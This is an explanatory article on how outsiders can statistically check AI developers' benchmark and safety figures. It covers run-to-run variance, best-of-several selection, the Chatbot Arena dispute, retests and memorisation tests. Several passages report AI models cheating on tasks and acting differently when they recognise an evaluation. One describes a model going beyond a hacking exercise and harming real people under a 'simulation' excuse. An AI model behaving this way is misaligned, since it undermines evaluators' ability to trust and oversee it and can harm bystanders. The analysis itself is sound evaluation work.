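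The test can also find faults other than fabricated data. In 2017 Carlisle flagged PREDIMED, the most influential trial of Mediterranean diets. Bastian (2018) reports in *A Mediterranean diet trial’s retraction and republication leaves a trail of questions* that the researchers then found randomisation problems affecting 21% of the participants. They retracted the paper and republished it with new analyses.

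### Why the test raises false alarms

*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) surveyed 5,087 trials, including PREDIMED. By chance, 10% of trials should fall within 0.05 of either end of the scale, but 15.2% of the unretracted trials and 43% of the retracted ones did. At a stricter threshold of one in 10,000, the test flagged 90 trials, when chance should have produced about one. Only eight of the 90 had been retracted, and the test missed the other 64 retracted trials.

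Some of the remaining 82 may deserve retraction too. But many flagged trials have an ordinary explanation, as Brown found when checking three from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In a hepatitis trial, one of the three baseline scores was the sum of the other two, and leaving it out raised the p-value from 0.00002 to 0.001. An epilepsy trial probably had a typing error in one group's average IQ. A psoriasis trial had apparently labelled standard deviations as standard errors, which implied that the patients' ages had a standard deviation of about 80 years. Correcting the labels raised that trial's p-value from 0.006 to about 0.79.

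The hepatitis case illustrates the most general problem, which is that the rows of a baseline table aren't independent. Height goes with weight, and one liver score goes with another. *Fishing for fakes with Fisher* (Senn, 2017) shows how this exaggerates Z. If every pair of z-scores among k rows has a correlation of r, Z is exaggerated by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1) × r), the same factor that widens a margin of error when answers come in clusters. With ten rows and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and correcting for it would raise Brown's 0.2% to about 6.5%.

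Senn also points out that many trials balance the groups within each hospital. That makes the groups more alike than simple random allocation would, so a carefully designed trial can look suspicious. Carlisle agreed, in a reply under Senn's article, that when chance explains the data poorly, the first assumption should be that the model is wrong.

Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, tested 568 trials from all areas of medicine and found that 26.2% had combined p-values at the extremes. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could explain 32 of these 149 trials. If every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.8, the extreme share would fall to 9.2%, slightly below what chance predicts. They doubt that correlations are that strong throughout, and they found no significant effect from balanced allocation. They recommend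 the method for choosing which trials need closer examination. Carlisle himself later examined individual patients' data, which reveal far more than averages do.

### Repeated runs that barely vary

For system cards, the nearest equivalent to a clinical trial's baseline table is a set of scores from repeated runs, which should also differ by about as much as chance would produce.

Suppose the invented card lists five runs of its 200-prompt refusal test, with 188, 189, 189, 189 and 190 refusals. The average is 189, or 94.5%. If each answer had an independent 94.5% chance of being a refusal, the count would have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of

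N × p(1 − p) = 200 × 0.945 × 0.055 = 10.4

A typical run would therefore land about three refusals from the average, but these runs are all within one. To test this, the reader adds up the squared distances from the average, which come to 2, and divides by 10.4 to get 0.19. With five runs, the result should follow a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and a value that low occurs about once in 230 times. Runs of 187, 188, 189, 190 and 191 would give 0.96, which is unremarkable because chance produces a value that low about 8% of the time.

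The once-in-230 figure depends on an assumption that is wrong for most AI tests. Every run uses the same prompts, and a model tends to respond to a given prompt the same way each time. The model might always refuse 185 of the prompts, never refuse seven, and refuse the other eight half the time. The average would still be 189, but only those eight prompts could change the score, so the variance would be 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2. The same five scores would then give a value of 1.0. A value that low would occur about 9% of the time, which is hardly suspicious.

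More generally, if prompt i is refused with probability pᵢ, the variance in the number of refusals between runs is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the prompts. This can't exceed N × p(1 − p), where p is the average probability, and it can be as low as zero if the developer uses settings that remove randomness from the answers. So very similar runs are weak evidence of anything unless an outsider has the item-level data. They are stronger evidence if the developer drew new prompts at random from a large pool for each run, because the variance is then N × p(1 − p).

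Too much variation is easier to interpret. If eight runs of the 200 prompts gave four scores of 88% and four of 100%, each score would be six points from the average. Independent answers would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.7 points, so the snapshot, the grader or the software would probably have changed between runs.

### A run of successes

Another kind of test, the excess-success test, checks whether a series of studies succeeded too often. A study's power is its probability of finding a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. If five independent studies each have a power of 0.6, the chance that all five succeed is 0.6 to the power 5, or about 8%. Researchers who report five successes out of five may have been lucky, or they may have left out failures or adjusted the analyses until the results were significant.

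For a system card, a success might be a significant improvement over the previous model. Suppose the new model's true refusal rate on harmful requests is 94% and the old one's is 88%, and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so the true gap of 6 points is only slightly more than the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance, and the power is about 56%. If a card reported eight separate tests of this kind, the probability that all eight would show a significant improvement is 0.56 to the power 8, or about 1%.

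Consistent success isn't suspicious when the improvements are large. GPT-5's deception rates were so far below o3's on coding tasks, broken tools and missing images that even 100 attempts per model would have given each comparison a statistical power above 99%. A reader should therefore expect three successes out of three.

A related method, the p-curve, examines the distribution of only the significant p-values, those below 0.05. When there is no real effect, these p-values spread evenly, so 20% are below 0.01 and 20% are between 0.04 and 0.05. When the effect is real and the studies have 80% power, about 74% are below 0.01 and only 3% are between 0.04 and 0.05. A cluster of results just under 0.05 therefore suggests that researchers tried several analyses and stopped when one reached significance.

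Either test would work only if a card listed the comparisons the developer planned in advance, because a reader who has to choose them can produce almost any p-curve by choosing differently. The card would also have to include the denominators, the standard errors (allowing for clustered prompts) and enough detail to calculate an exact p-value for each comparison. The comparisons would need to use separate prompts, since scores from overlapping prompts tend to rise and fall together.

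Few AI tests come with this material. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a review of AI benchmarks found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Developers also have less reason than psychologists to seek statistically significant results, because they can publish a favourable difference without testing it.

### Results just inside a threshold

Developers have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a score just below a threshold is more convenient for them than one just above it. If nobody influences the results, about half the scores in a narrow band around a threshold should fall on each side. A reader can count the scores on each side and calculate how often a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven.

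The test is weak when only a few results are near a threshold. Four out of four would fall on the favourable side by chance 6% of the time, so even the most extreme outcome wouldn't meet the usual 5% standard. Five out of five would meet it, since that would happen by chance 3% of the time. But suppose a developer seriously manipulated its results and moved half of the unfavourable ones across the threshold. Three-quarters of the results would then be favourable, and the test would detect the manipulation only 24% of the time, when all five were favourable. With 20 results near a threshold, a reader would need at least 15 on the favourable side to meet the 5% standard, and the same manipulation would produce that about 62% of the time.

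A single card rarely has even five scores close to a numerical threshold, and many thresholds, like Anthropic's CB-1, are descriptions in words. Pooling cards from several developers and years would provide more scores, but their thresholds measure different things. An honest developer could also produce a lopsided count by withholding models that score above the threshold, since those models' results would never appear in a card.

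Two other checks from scientific fraud detection suit these scores poorly. The first uses Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many collections spanning several orders of magnitude begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Percentages stop at 100, and refusal rates cluster in the nineties, so most of them begin with 9 even when reported honestly. The second, the last-digit test, assumes that final digits are about equally common. But if a test has 200 prompts and its results are reported to one decimal place, every correct percentage ends in 0 or 5. Both checks also need far more numbers than a typical safety table contains.

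### Publishing the best of several results

None of these patterns need appear when a developer runs an honest test several times and publishes only the best result. This selective reporting is inflation that leaves no inconsistency, but a reader can still work out how large it could be. Suppose a developer has k results that are equally good in truth and differ only by chance, each with the same standard error. Let F(x) be the probability that one result lies less than x standard errors above the true value. All k results lie below that point with probability F(x) to the power k, so the best result has an even chance of exceeding x when

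F(x)^k = 0.5

For ten results, F(x) is the tenth root of 0.5, or 0.933, which corresponds to x = 1.50 on a bell curve. The average gain is slightly larger, at 1.54, because the best result is occasionally very high.

| Equally good results | Average gain from publishing the best, in standard errors | Chance that its 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 88% |
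| 10 | 1.54 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 28% |

If the true refusal rate in the invented test is 94%, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.68 points. A developer who ran the test on ten different sets of 200 prompts and published the best score would show roughly 96.5% on the card, on average, which is about two and a half points above the true rate.

Reusing the same 200 prompts in every run makes the gain smaller, because the choice of prompts then can't cause differences between runs. If only eight prompts have answers that can change between runs, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 points and the gain from picking the best of ten runs is about 1.1 points.

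If the results come from ten model variants that really differ, the best score probably belongs to a better-than-average variant, and choosing that variant is sensible. When the real differences between variants are as large as the standard error, about half of the top variant's lead over the average is real and half is luck. The developer can remove the inflation from luck by testing that variant again on new prompts and publishing the second score.

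### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. The scores measure people's preferences rather than safety, but selection works the same way for both kinds of results.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million comparisons involving 243 models. They found that companies could test several unreleased variants under false names and choose which scores to publish. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate image leaderboard. Several of the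 researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a competing developer.

They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which ran the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the identical copies' scores lie within each other's margins of error. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company can exploit this noise by picking the higher score, so the objection doesn't answer the criticism.

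The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues write in their summary that simulated testing of ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text they write that 20 variants raised it by about 50. The expected best score can't fall as variants are added, so the two figures can't describe the same simulation. One may be left over from an earlier draft. LMArena raises the more basic objection that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers chose that spread arbitrarily.

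LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. If the 50 variants were equally good, an 11-point gain would imply a standard error of about 5 points. With the standard error of 11 points in the Cohere experiment, the gain would be about 24 points. The gain therefore depends heavily on how many votes each variant has when the company chooses between them.

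Singh and colleagues also argue that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing. LMArena says that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Private variants give a company a second advantage by letting it collect more of the questions that visitors ask. In an experiment, training on data from the site raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a similar gain on the site itself.

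In a statement quoted at the time by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 model was a version customised for human preference. They added the publicly downloadable version separately.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private score permanently and limit the number of variants a company could test, for instance to three at a time. Instead, LMArena first promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, apply a similar label to every model a company tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. Companies may still test several variants, and only they receive the results for the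 ones they don't release.

New votes are a good way to correct the inflated score because they are independent of the luck that helped the winner, but they don't show outsiders how many variants lost. Willison had complained that the operators' first reply skipped this point, which mattered to him because the hidden scores would show how well companies were doing at building useful models.

System cards give outsiders even less evidence. Singh and colleagues could find the private variants because the site showed their answers to the public. When a developer tests 27 snapshots on its own computers, outsiders have no such answers to examine.

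### Choosing the questions, the setup and the tests

A developer can also select results after a single run. Suppose the invented test had ten topics with 50 prompts each, and the model's true refusal rate was 94% in all of them. Some topics would still score higher than others by chance. If the developer reported only the five best, their average would be about 96.5%, the same gain as from publishing the best of ten complete tests. A reader can suspect this when a developer reports fewer topics or items than the full test contains, as with the 477 of 500 tasks in OpenAI's SWE-bench chart. A developer may have a legitimate reason to leave items out, such as broken software, but it should be able to state the rule it used and show that it chose the rule before seeing the scores.

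Unequal test setups can also skew a comparison between models. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 scored almost three points higher with several agents than with one. If a card compared the higher figure with a rival's single-agent score, almost three points of the gap could come from the setup. Chan argues in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that leading AI labs use release announcements to mislead consumers, journalists and each other. A reader can disregard any comparison where the setups differ in the developer's favour.

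Dropping a whole test is the simplest way to select results and leaves the least evidence. A reader can notice the omission and ask for the result only if the developer included the test in an earlier card. Even then, the omission proves little, because developers have good reason to retire tests that every model passes.

Reporting the highest score can be a cautious choice when the test measures dangerous capabilities. A developer may test several snapshots of a model on questions about biological weapons and report only the best result. This makes the model look more dangerous, which is against the developer's interest, and it lowers the risk of missing an ability that one snapshot showed by chance and another didn't. On a test of 108 questions, ten snapshots that all truly score 44% could produce a highest score about seven points above that, or less if they all answer the same questions.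 Because of this bias, the highest score isn't comparable with another model's single score, but it is reasonable to compare it with a safety threshold.

Selecting the highest score can therefore inflate the results in one table of a card but be the cautious choice in another. Readers need the developer to state how many results it chose from and which rule it used.

### Scores above the ceiling

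A score can also be too good for the test itself, because many tests contain faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns in models' answers to flag questions that may be invalid for experts to review. For example, a question might be flagged if weak models get it right and strong models get it wrong. In a shorter article about the work, Truong lists three kinds of fault: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and grading problems, such as marking "4.00" wrong because the key gives "4".

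Errors in a test's answer key limit how high a model can honestly score. If the key is wrong for 30 questions on a 500-question multiple-choice test, a model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on those 30 and score 94%. If another 20 questions each had two defensible answers, the model would match the key on about half of them and score about 92%.

Suppose a developer reports 97%, or 485 answers that match the key. Even if the model matched the key on every sound or ambiguous question, at least 15 of its matches must be on questions where the key is wrong. The model most likely got those wrong answers from the key itself, which it may have seen in its training data and memorised.

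A score above the ceiling has other possible explanations. The model may have learned the same mistake from a textbook that the question writers used, or the developer may have corrected the key or removed the faulty questions, so that the ceiling no longer applies. The experts who counted the errors may also be wrong about some of them. A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that memorised half of the answers could easily score 85%.

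Memorised answers make a model look more hazardous than it is on a dangerous-capability test, so a score above the ceiling makes the developer look worse. On a refusal test, they can make the model look safer than it is. If 10 of the 200 prompts in the invented test were harmless questions mislabelled as harmful, a model with perfect judgement would answer those 10 and score 95%. A model that scored 99.5% would have refused at least nine of them. Either it refuses too much, which the over-refusal rate might confirm, or its training included these prompts or very similar ones.

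## What running the tests again can show

All the checks so far use figures the developer chose to publish. But most of the models behind those figures are sold to the public, so an outsider can send a model the same prompts and count the refusals again. Government auditors also test models directly. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, ran covert tests of chatbots in 2026.

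Repeating a refusal test is fairly simple if the developer has published the prompts. The outsider selects the model's dated identifier in the programming interface, copies the settings from the card, and runs and grades the prompts. Tests that need long reasoning cost more to run. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, describes a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. Running one model on it five times at one setting used about 56 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), not counting those the graders used.

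### What has to match

A different result is evidence against the published number only if the rerun used the same model snapshot, grader and test setup, including the computing budget and any safeguards. The same condition applies when comparing scores from two documents.

The model snapshot is the hardest of these to confirm, because none of the companies Abraham and Bucknall examined lets outsiders verify it. Running the test soon after release helps, because the developer has had less time to change the model.

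Small differences in a test's setup can greatly change the results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three versions of the instructions. Cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution, fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest ones, but the added warnings increased cheating in four models. An outsider who leaves out one sentence of the developer's prompt may therefore get a different result.

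The computing budget can matter as much as the choice of model. Patel and colleagues ran 11 models with different amounts of reasoning, and several model families gained 0.6 to 0.9 units of ability between their lowest and highest settings, on a scale where all the systems spanned about three units. A bigger budget can also lower the raw score. At its highest setting, GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable answer 2.3% of the time. Counting those failures as wrong answers put the highest setting below the second-highest, and treating them as missing reversed the order.

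Safeguards make repeated tests harder to compare with reported scores mainly in the most dangerous subjects. Like the earlier pairs, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos has looser safeguards mostly in biology and cybersecurity. An outsider who tests Fable on biology and compares the result with a Mythos score is partly measuring the difference in safeguards.

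Developers often test dangerous capabilities on model variants that the public can't use. An outsider who gets a lower score with the public version therefore learns little about the developer's figure. A clearly higher score would suggest that the developer had underestimated what the model can do, because safeguards normally lower scores on such tasks.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of 500 harmful requests. An outsider tries 200 new requests of the same kind and finds a refusal rate of 96%. The standard error of the difference between two independent percentages is

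SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁) / N₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / N₂ )

The standard error of the gap is 1.46 percentage points, so the 3-point gap has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 5.9 points. The formula is rough when failures are this rare, but a reader can also compare the counts directly. The developer had 5 failures in 500 attempts and the outsider had 8 in 200. If the true failure rate were the same in both tests, the outsider would get 3.7 of the 13 failures on average, and 8 or more only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

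A difference in grading could still explain the gap. If the developer's grader would have counted just two of the outsider's eight failures as refusals, the outsider's rate would be 97% and the interval for the gap would run from −0.5 to 4.5 points, which includes zero. A small bias in the outsider's grader could also produce the original result. If it mistakes 3% of refusals for failures, a model that truly refuses 99% of requests will appear to refuse 96%.

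Biases of that size are common among AI graders. Patel and colleagues had five AI models grade the same answers, and the average scores differed by up to 8.2 points. But the graders almost completely agreed on which systems were better. An outsider using a different grader can therefore check a ranking more reliably than a percentage. Testing an older model from the same card also helps. If the outsider's rates for both models are three points lower than the reported ones, the grader or the setup is more likely to be the cause than a mistake in one score.

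With only eight failures, the outsider should also read them all, and grade them again with the developer's instructions if the card includes them.

Repeating the test with the developer's own 500 prompts checks whether the published number is reproducible, while using new prompts checks whether the result extends beyond the original list. However, the new prompts may be harder than the originals. If the model's true refusal rate is 96%, a re-test with 200 prompts will show a statistically significant gap from the reported 99% only about half the time, compared with about 86% of the time for a re-test with 500 prompts.

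A small re-test also gives the developer only weak support when the numbers agree. If the outsider finds 197 refusals in 200 attempts, or 98.5%, the gap between the reported and true refusal rates could still be as large as 2.4 points, and the model might be failing at more than three times the reported rate.

Outsiders also have to account for luck. Someone who repeats 20 accurately reported tests has about a 64% chance of finding at least one gap that looks significant at the 5% level. If the developer published the best of several runs, even a perfect re-test will usually give a lower score.

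### Gaps between developers and outside testers

The best-known gap between reported and retested scores is for OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems. When the model went on sale in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI appears to have used a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used one with 290. With that many problems, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. The gap of about 15 points is roughly twice that margin, so chance is a very poor explanation.

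Hardly anything else matched, however. OpenAI had used a very large computing budget, and Epoch AI suggested it might also have had better internal tools. The model had changed too, and OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use. OpenAI's own December chart also included a lower score, for a smaller budget, that was close to Epoch AI's. Both results may well be accurate, but the headline figure described a model and a computing budget that customers couldn't buy.

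Hacking tests raise a different problem, because a model can pass by cheating. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic reported a score of nearly 100% for Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, without an audit for cheating. Anthropic called the benchmark "saturated", meaning it had become too easy to be useful. In Kouremetis's own experiment, 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks with the ordinary instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating.

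These percentages are consistent. If each of the 22 models attempted each of the 23 tasks once, there would be 506 attempts, and a 41.5% pass rate would mean 210 passes. Kouremetis reports that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, which would be 78 passes. The remaining 132 would be 26.1% of all attempts.

But an average over 22 models can't show how much of Opus 4.6's Cybench score came from cheating. In earlier audits, the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. The second figure is the better comparison with 37.1%, because both are shares of successes, and 37.1% is still about eleven times as high. Anthropic's score may be sound, but readers can't tell from the card.

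Excluding cheating doesn't always produce one clearly correct score. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to *The Score on the Box*, an article by LayerLens, a company that sells AI testing, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if attempts that involved cheating were dropped. If a model cheats mostly on hard tasks, dropping those attempts makes the test easier.

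On a dangerous-capability test, counting cheating as failure produces the most reassuring result, even though a model that gets into a system by an unapproved route has still got in. The same rule is the strictest one when a developer is advertising the model's abilities.

Outside testers and developers sometimes agree, even on results that embarrass the developer. In July 2026 the UK's AISI ran a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had internet access and lacked its usual cyber safeguards. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested.

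Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%, so the agreement is more convincing on the kind of behaviour than on its exact frequency. AISI also repeated the exercise in simulated copies of the original environment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked in these simulations too, and that models from other companies behaved similarly.

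### Testing for memorised items

Repeating a test with the same questions can't detect memorisation, because a model that learned the answers in training will give them again. To detect it, an outsider has to change the questions in some way.

The cleanest method is to compare public items with private ones. A benchmark's creators write all the items together, divide them at random or balance the two groups, and publish only one group. A model that has memorised the public items should do better on them than on the private ones. Patel and colleagues published 615 of their 820 problems and kept 205 private. They kept all 820 private until they had finished the tests in their paper, so the models they tested could not have trained on the problems. Any difference between those models' scores on the two groups must come from chance or difficulty, which gives a baseline for judging later models.

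To use the baseline, an outsider would subtract the earlier models' gap from the new model's gap:

excess = (public − private) for the new model − (public − private) for the earlier models

Suppose the earlier models averaged 60% on the public problems and 59% on the private ones, while a new model scores 78% and 69%. The gap between public and private scores is 9 points for the new model and 1 point for the earlier models, so the excess is 8 points. We shouldn't expect the earlier models to have gained as much on the public problems.

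Small amounts of memorisation are hard to detect this way. If a model would solve 70% of the problems without memorisation, and each answer is either right or wrong, the 95% margin on the gap between 615 public and 205 private problems is about ±7 points. Memorising a problem raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong, which happens 30% of the time. A 7-point gap would therefore require memorising about a quarter of the public problems. Comparing many models on the same problems can narrow the margin, but a model that has memorised 5% of the public problems will probably still go undetected.

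Private test questions may not stay private, because anyone who tests a commercial model sends the questions to its developer's computers. Patel and colleagues used services whose agreements forbid training on the data. Outsiders without such agreements can safely use each private question only once, since the developer could then train on it.

If all the items are public, the outsider can reword them. Suppose a model refuses 196 of 200 published harmful prompts but only 180 of the reworded versions. The useful evidence is in the prompts where the two results differ, say 18 where the model refused only the original and two where it refused only the reworded version. If the wording made no difference, those 20 prompts would split like coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 2,500 times.

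That would be strong evidence that the wording matters, but weaker evidence of memorisation. The model may have learned to react to words such as "bomb" without ever having seen these prompts, or the new versions may have disguised the harmful intent. An outsider can check for disguised intent by asking people to rate how harmful each version seems, without telling them which is which. The lower rate matters for misuse in either case, since attackers don't copy their requests from a benchmark.

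An outsider can also check whether the model was trained on the test file. One way is to give the model the first half of a test item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Some test creators also put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. A model that can reproduce the canary was trained on the file or on something that quoted it.

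A subtler test uses the order of the items. A model that was not trained on the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to the published order than to any other. The outsider measures the probability that the model assigns to the published order and to 99 random orders. Without training on the file, the published order would have only a one in a hundred chance of ranking first. The test requires access to the model's probabilities for a given text, which many commercial services don't provide.

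A developer may have trained a model on the test even if none of these traces turn up. It may have used paraphrases of the questions or trained the model not to reproduce long quotations, and the model could then give the right answers without being able to recite the questions.

### Why a different test isn't a re-test

Many outside groups write their own tests instead of repeating the developers'. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs new models on them, and keeps the items private so that developers can't train on them. This also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests exactly.

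Three of its November results show the kind of comparison readers can make. The safeguard columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
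| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A scenario can have more than one variant, and Gray Swan averages the rates of the 25 scenarios, so a score doesn't have to be a whole number of runs out of 125 (25 × 5). The GRIM test therefore doesn't apply with 125 as the denominator, and the 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol can't be ruled out that way.

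The scores are also less precise than they look. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Its score differs from Astra's by 3.3 points, about the size of that margin, so it is uncertain which of the two cheats less. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and its difference from either model is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the data for each model and environment. The published data makes its arithmetic easier for outsiders to check than a typical developer's.

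Suppose OpenAI had reported that Astra refuses 99.5% of harmful biology requests. Gray Swan's figure of 2.9% for broken biological safeguards wouldn't show that OpenAI's number was wrong, because the two figures may measure different things. Gray Swan collects attacks through public jailbreaking competitions, while a developer may mostly test plain requests. A model can refuse nearly all plain requests and still fail against one skilled attack in 35.

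Even two outside tests of cheating can disagree considerably. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on its own unfinished benchmark, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The two models tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. The tests use different tasks and may define cheating differently, so neither result refutes the other, but we can learn little about a model in general from a single cheating rate.

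Results can also differ because of the grader. In its own study of cheating, AISI counts an action as cheating if the model breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. AISI warns that the AI monitor it uses to find such actions may miss some, so the reported rates are lower bounds. If the monitor caught 80% of cheating runs and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 8% would mean a true rate of 10%. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the study ran each of five models 475 times and that every model tried to cheat at least once.

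An outsider can refute a broad claim with a different test from the developer's. If a developer writes that its model never cheats, one well-documented case of cheating is enough. But to show that a specific result is wrong, such as a 99% refusal rate on 500 prompts, an outsider needs those prompts and the same conditions. Most claims in system cards fall between these two. For those, a poor result on a good outside test is a reason to trust the developer's general conclusion less, but it doesn't show that the reported number is wrong.

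### When the model recognises the test

An outsider can match every setting, reproduce the developer's score exactly and still get a misleading result. If the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each, the developer and the outsider will both measure only how it behaves in tests.

AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

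A model can consider the question without reaching an answer, or reach one and behave the same anyway. The 96% is therefore compatible with the 43% Anthropic reported for the same model, which covers only transcripts where awareness seemed to shape a choice. cheema notes that the comparable figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema also objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

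A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when peralice added a line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment.

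The arithmetic shows why repeating a test wouldn't help. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the test runs, the measured rate will be

a × 7% + (1 − a) × 34%

If the model recognises 96% of the runs as tests, the measured cheating rate is about 8%, and every careful outsider who uses the same test will find about the same rate. But if real users' tasks never look like tests to the model, it will cheat on 34% of them. These inputs are only illustrative, since the 96% comes from a different test and measures something weaker than recognition.

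Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. A model that behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real might be safer in ordinary use than its test score suggests. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, but there is good reason to doubt this excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues report that its justifications for thinking so were invalid, and that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

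The same uncertainty applies to the apparent improvement in newer models. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether these models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Running the same tests again would produce the same improved scores under either explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester has to vary the signs that give a test away, such as artificial names, unusually convenient shortcuts or an explicit statement that the task is a benchmark, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes.

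## What is lost when the raw data is withheld

Rerunning a test produces new answers, so it can't show how the developer's grader marked the original ones or whether a software fault lost some of them before anyone calculated the score. That information is in the item-level data, which developers rarely publish. Anthropic could correct its BrowseComp scores because it still had the transcripts and could search them for answers the model had reached in unintended ways. Outsiders have to work from the summaries the developer chose to publish.

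### What each check needs

| Check | What a reader needs | What disables it |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM test | Percentage, number of prompts and number of runs | No denominator, or too few decimal places |
| Margin of error | Percentage, margin, confidence level and denominator | No margin |
| Search for possible counts in a two-class test | Size of each class and several scores for the same items | No class sizes |
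| Adding up subtotals | Overall rate, group rates and group sizes | No group rates |
| Comparing documents | Snapshot, test version, grader, setup and old copies | No version details or no archive |
| Variation between runs | Each run's score and, to interpret it, each item's results | Only an average |
| Tests for selective reporting | Every planned comparison and every result | Unpublished results |
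| Re-testing | Prompts, grading instructions, setup and the same snapshot | Private prompts or no access to the model |
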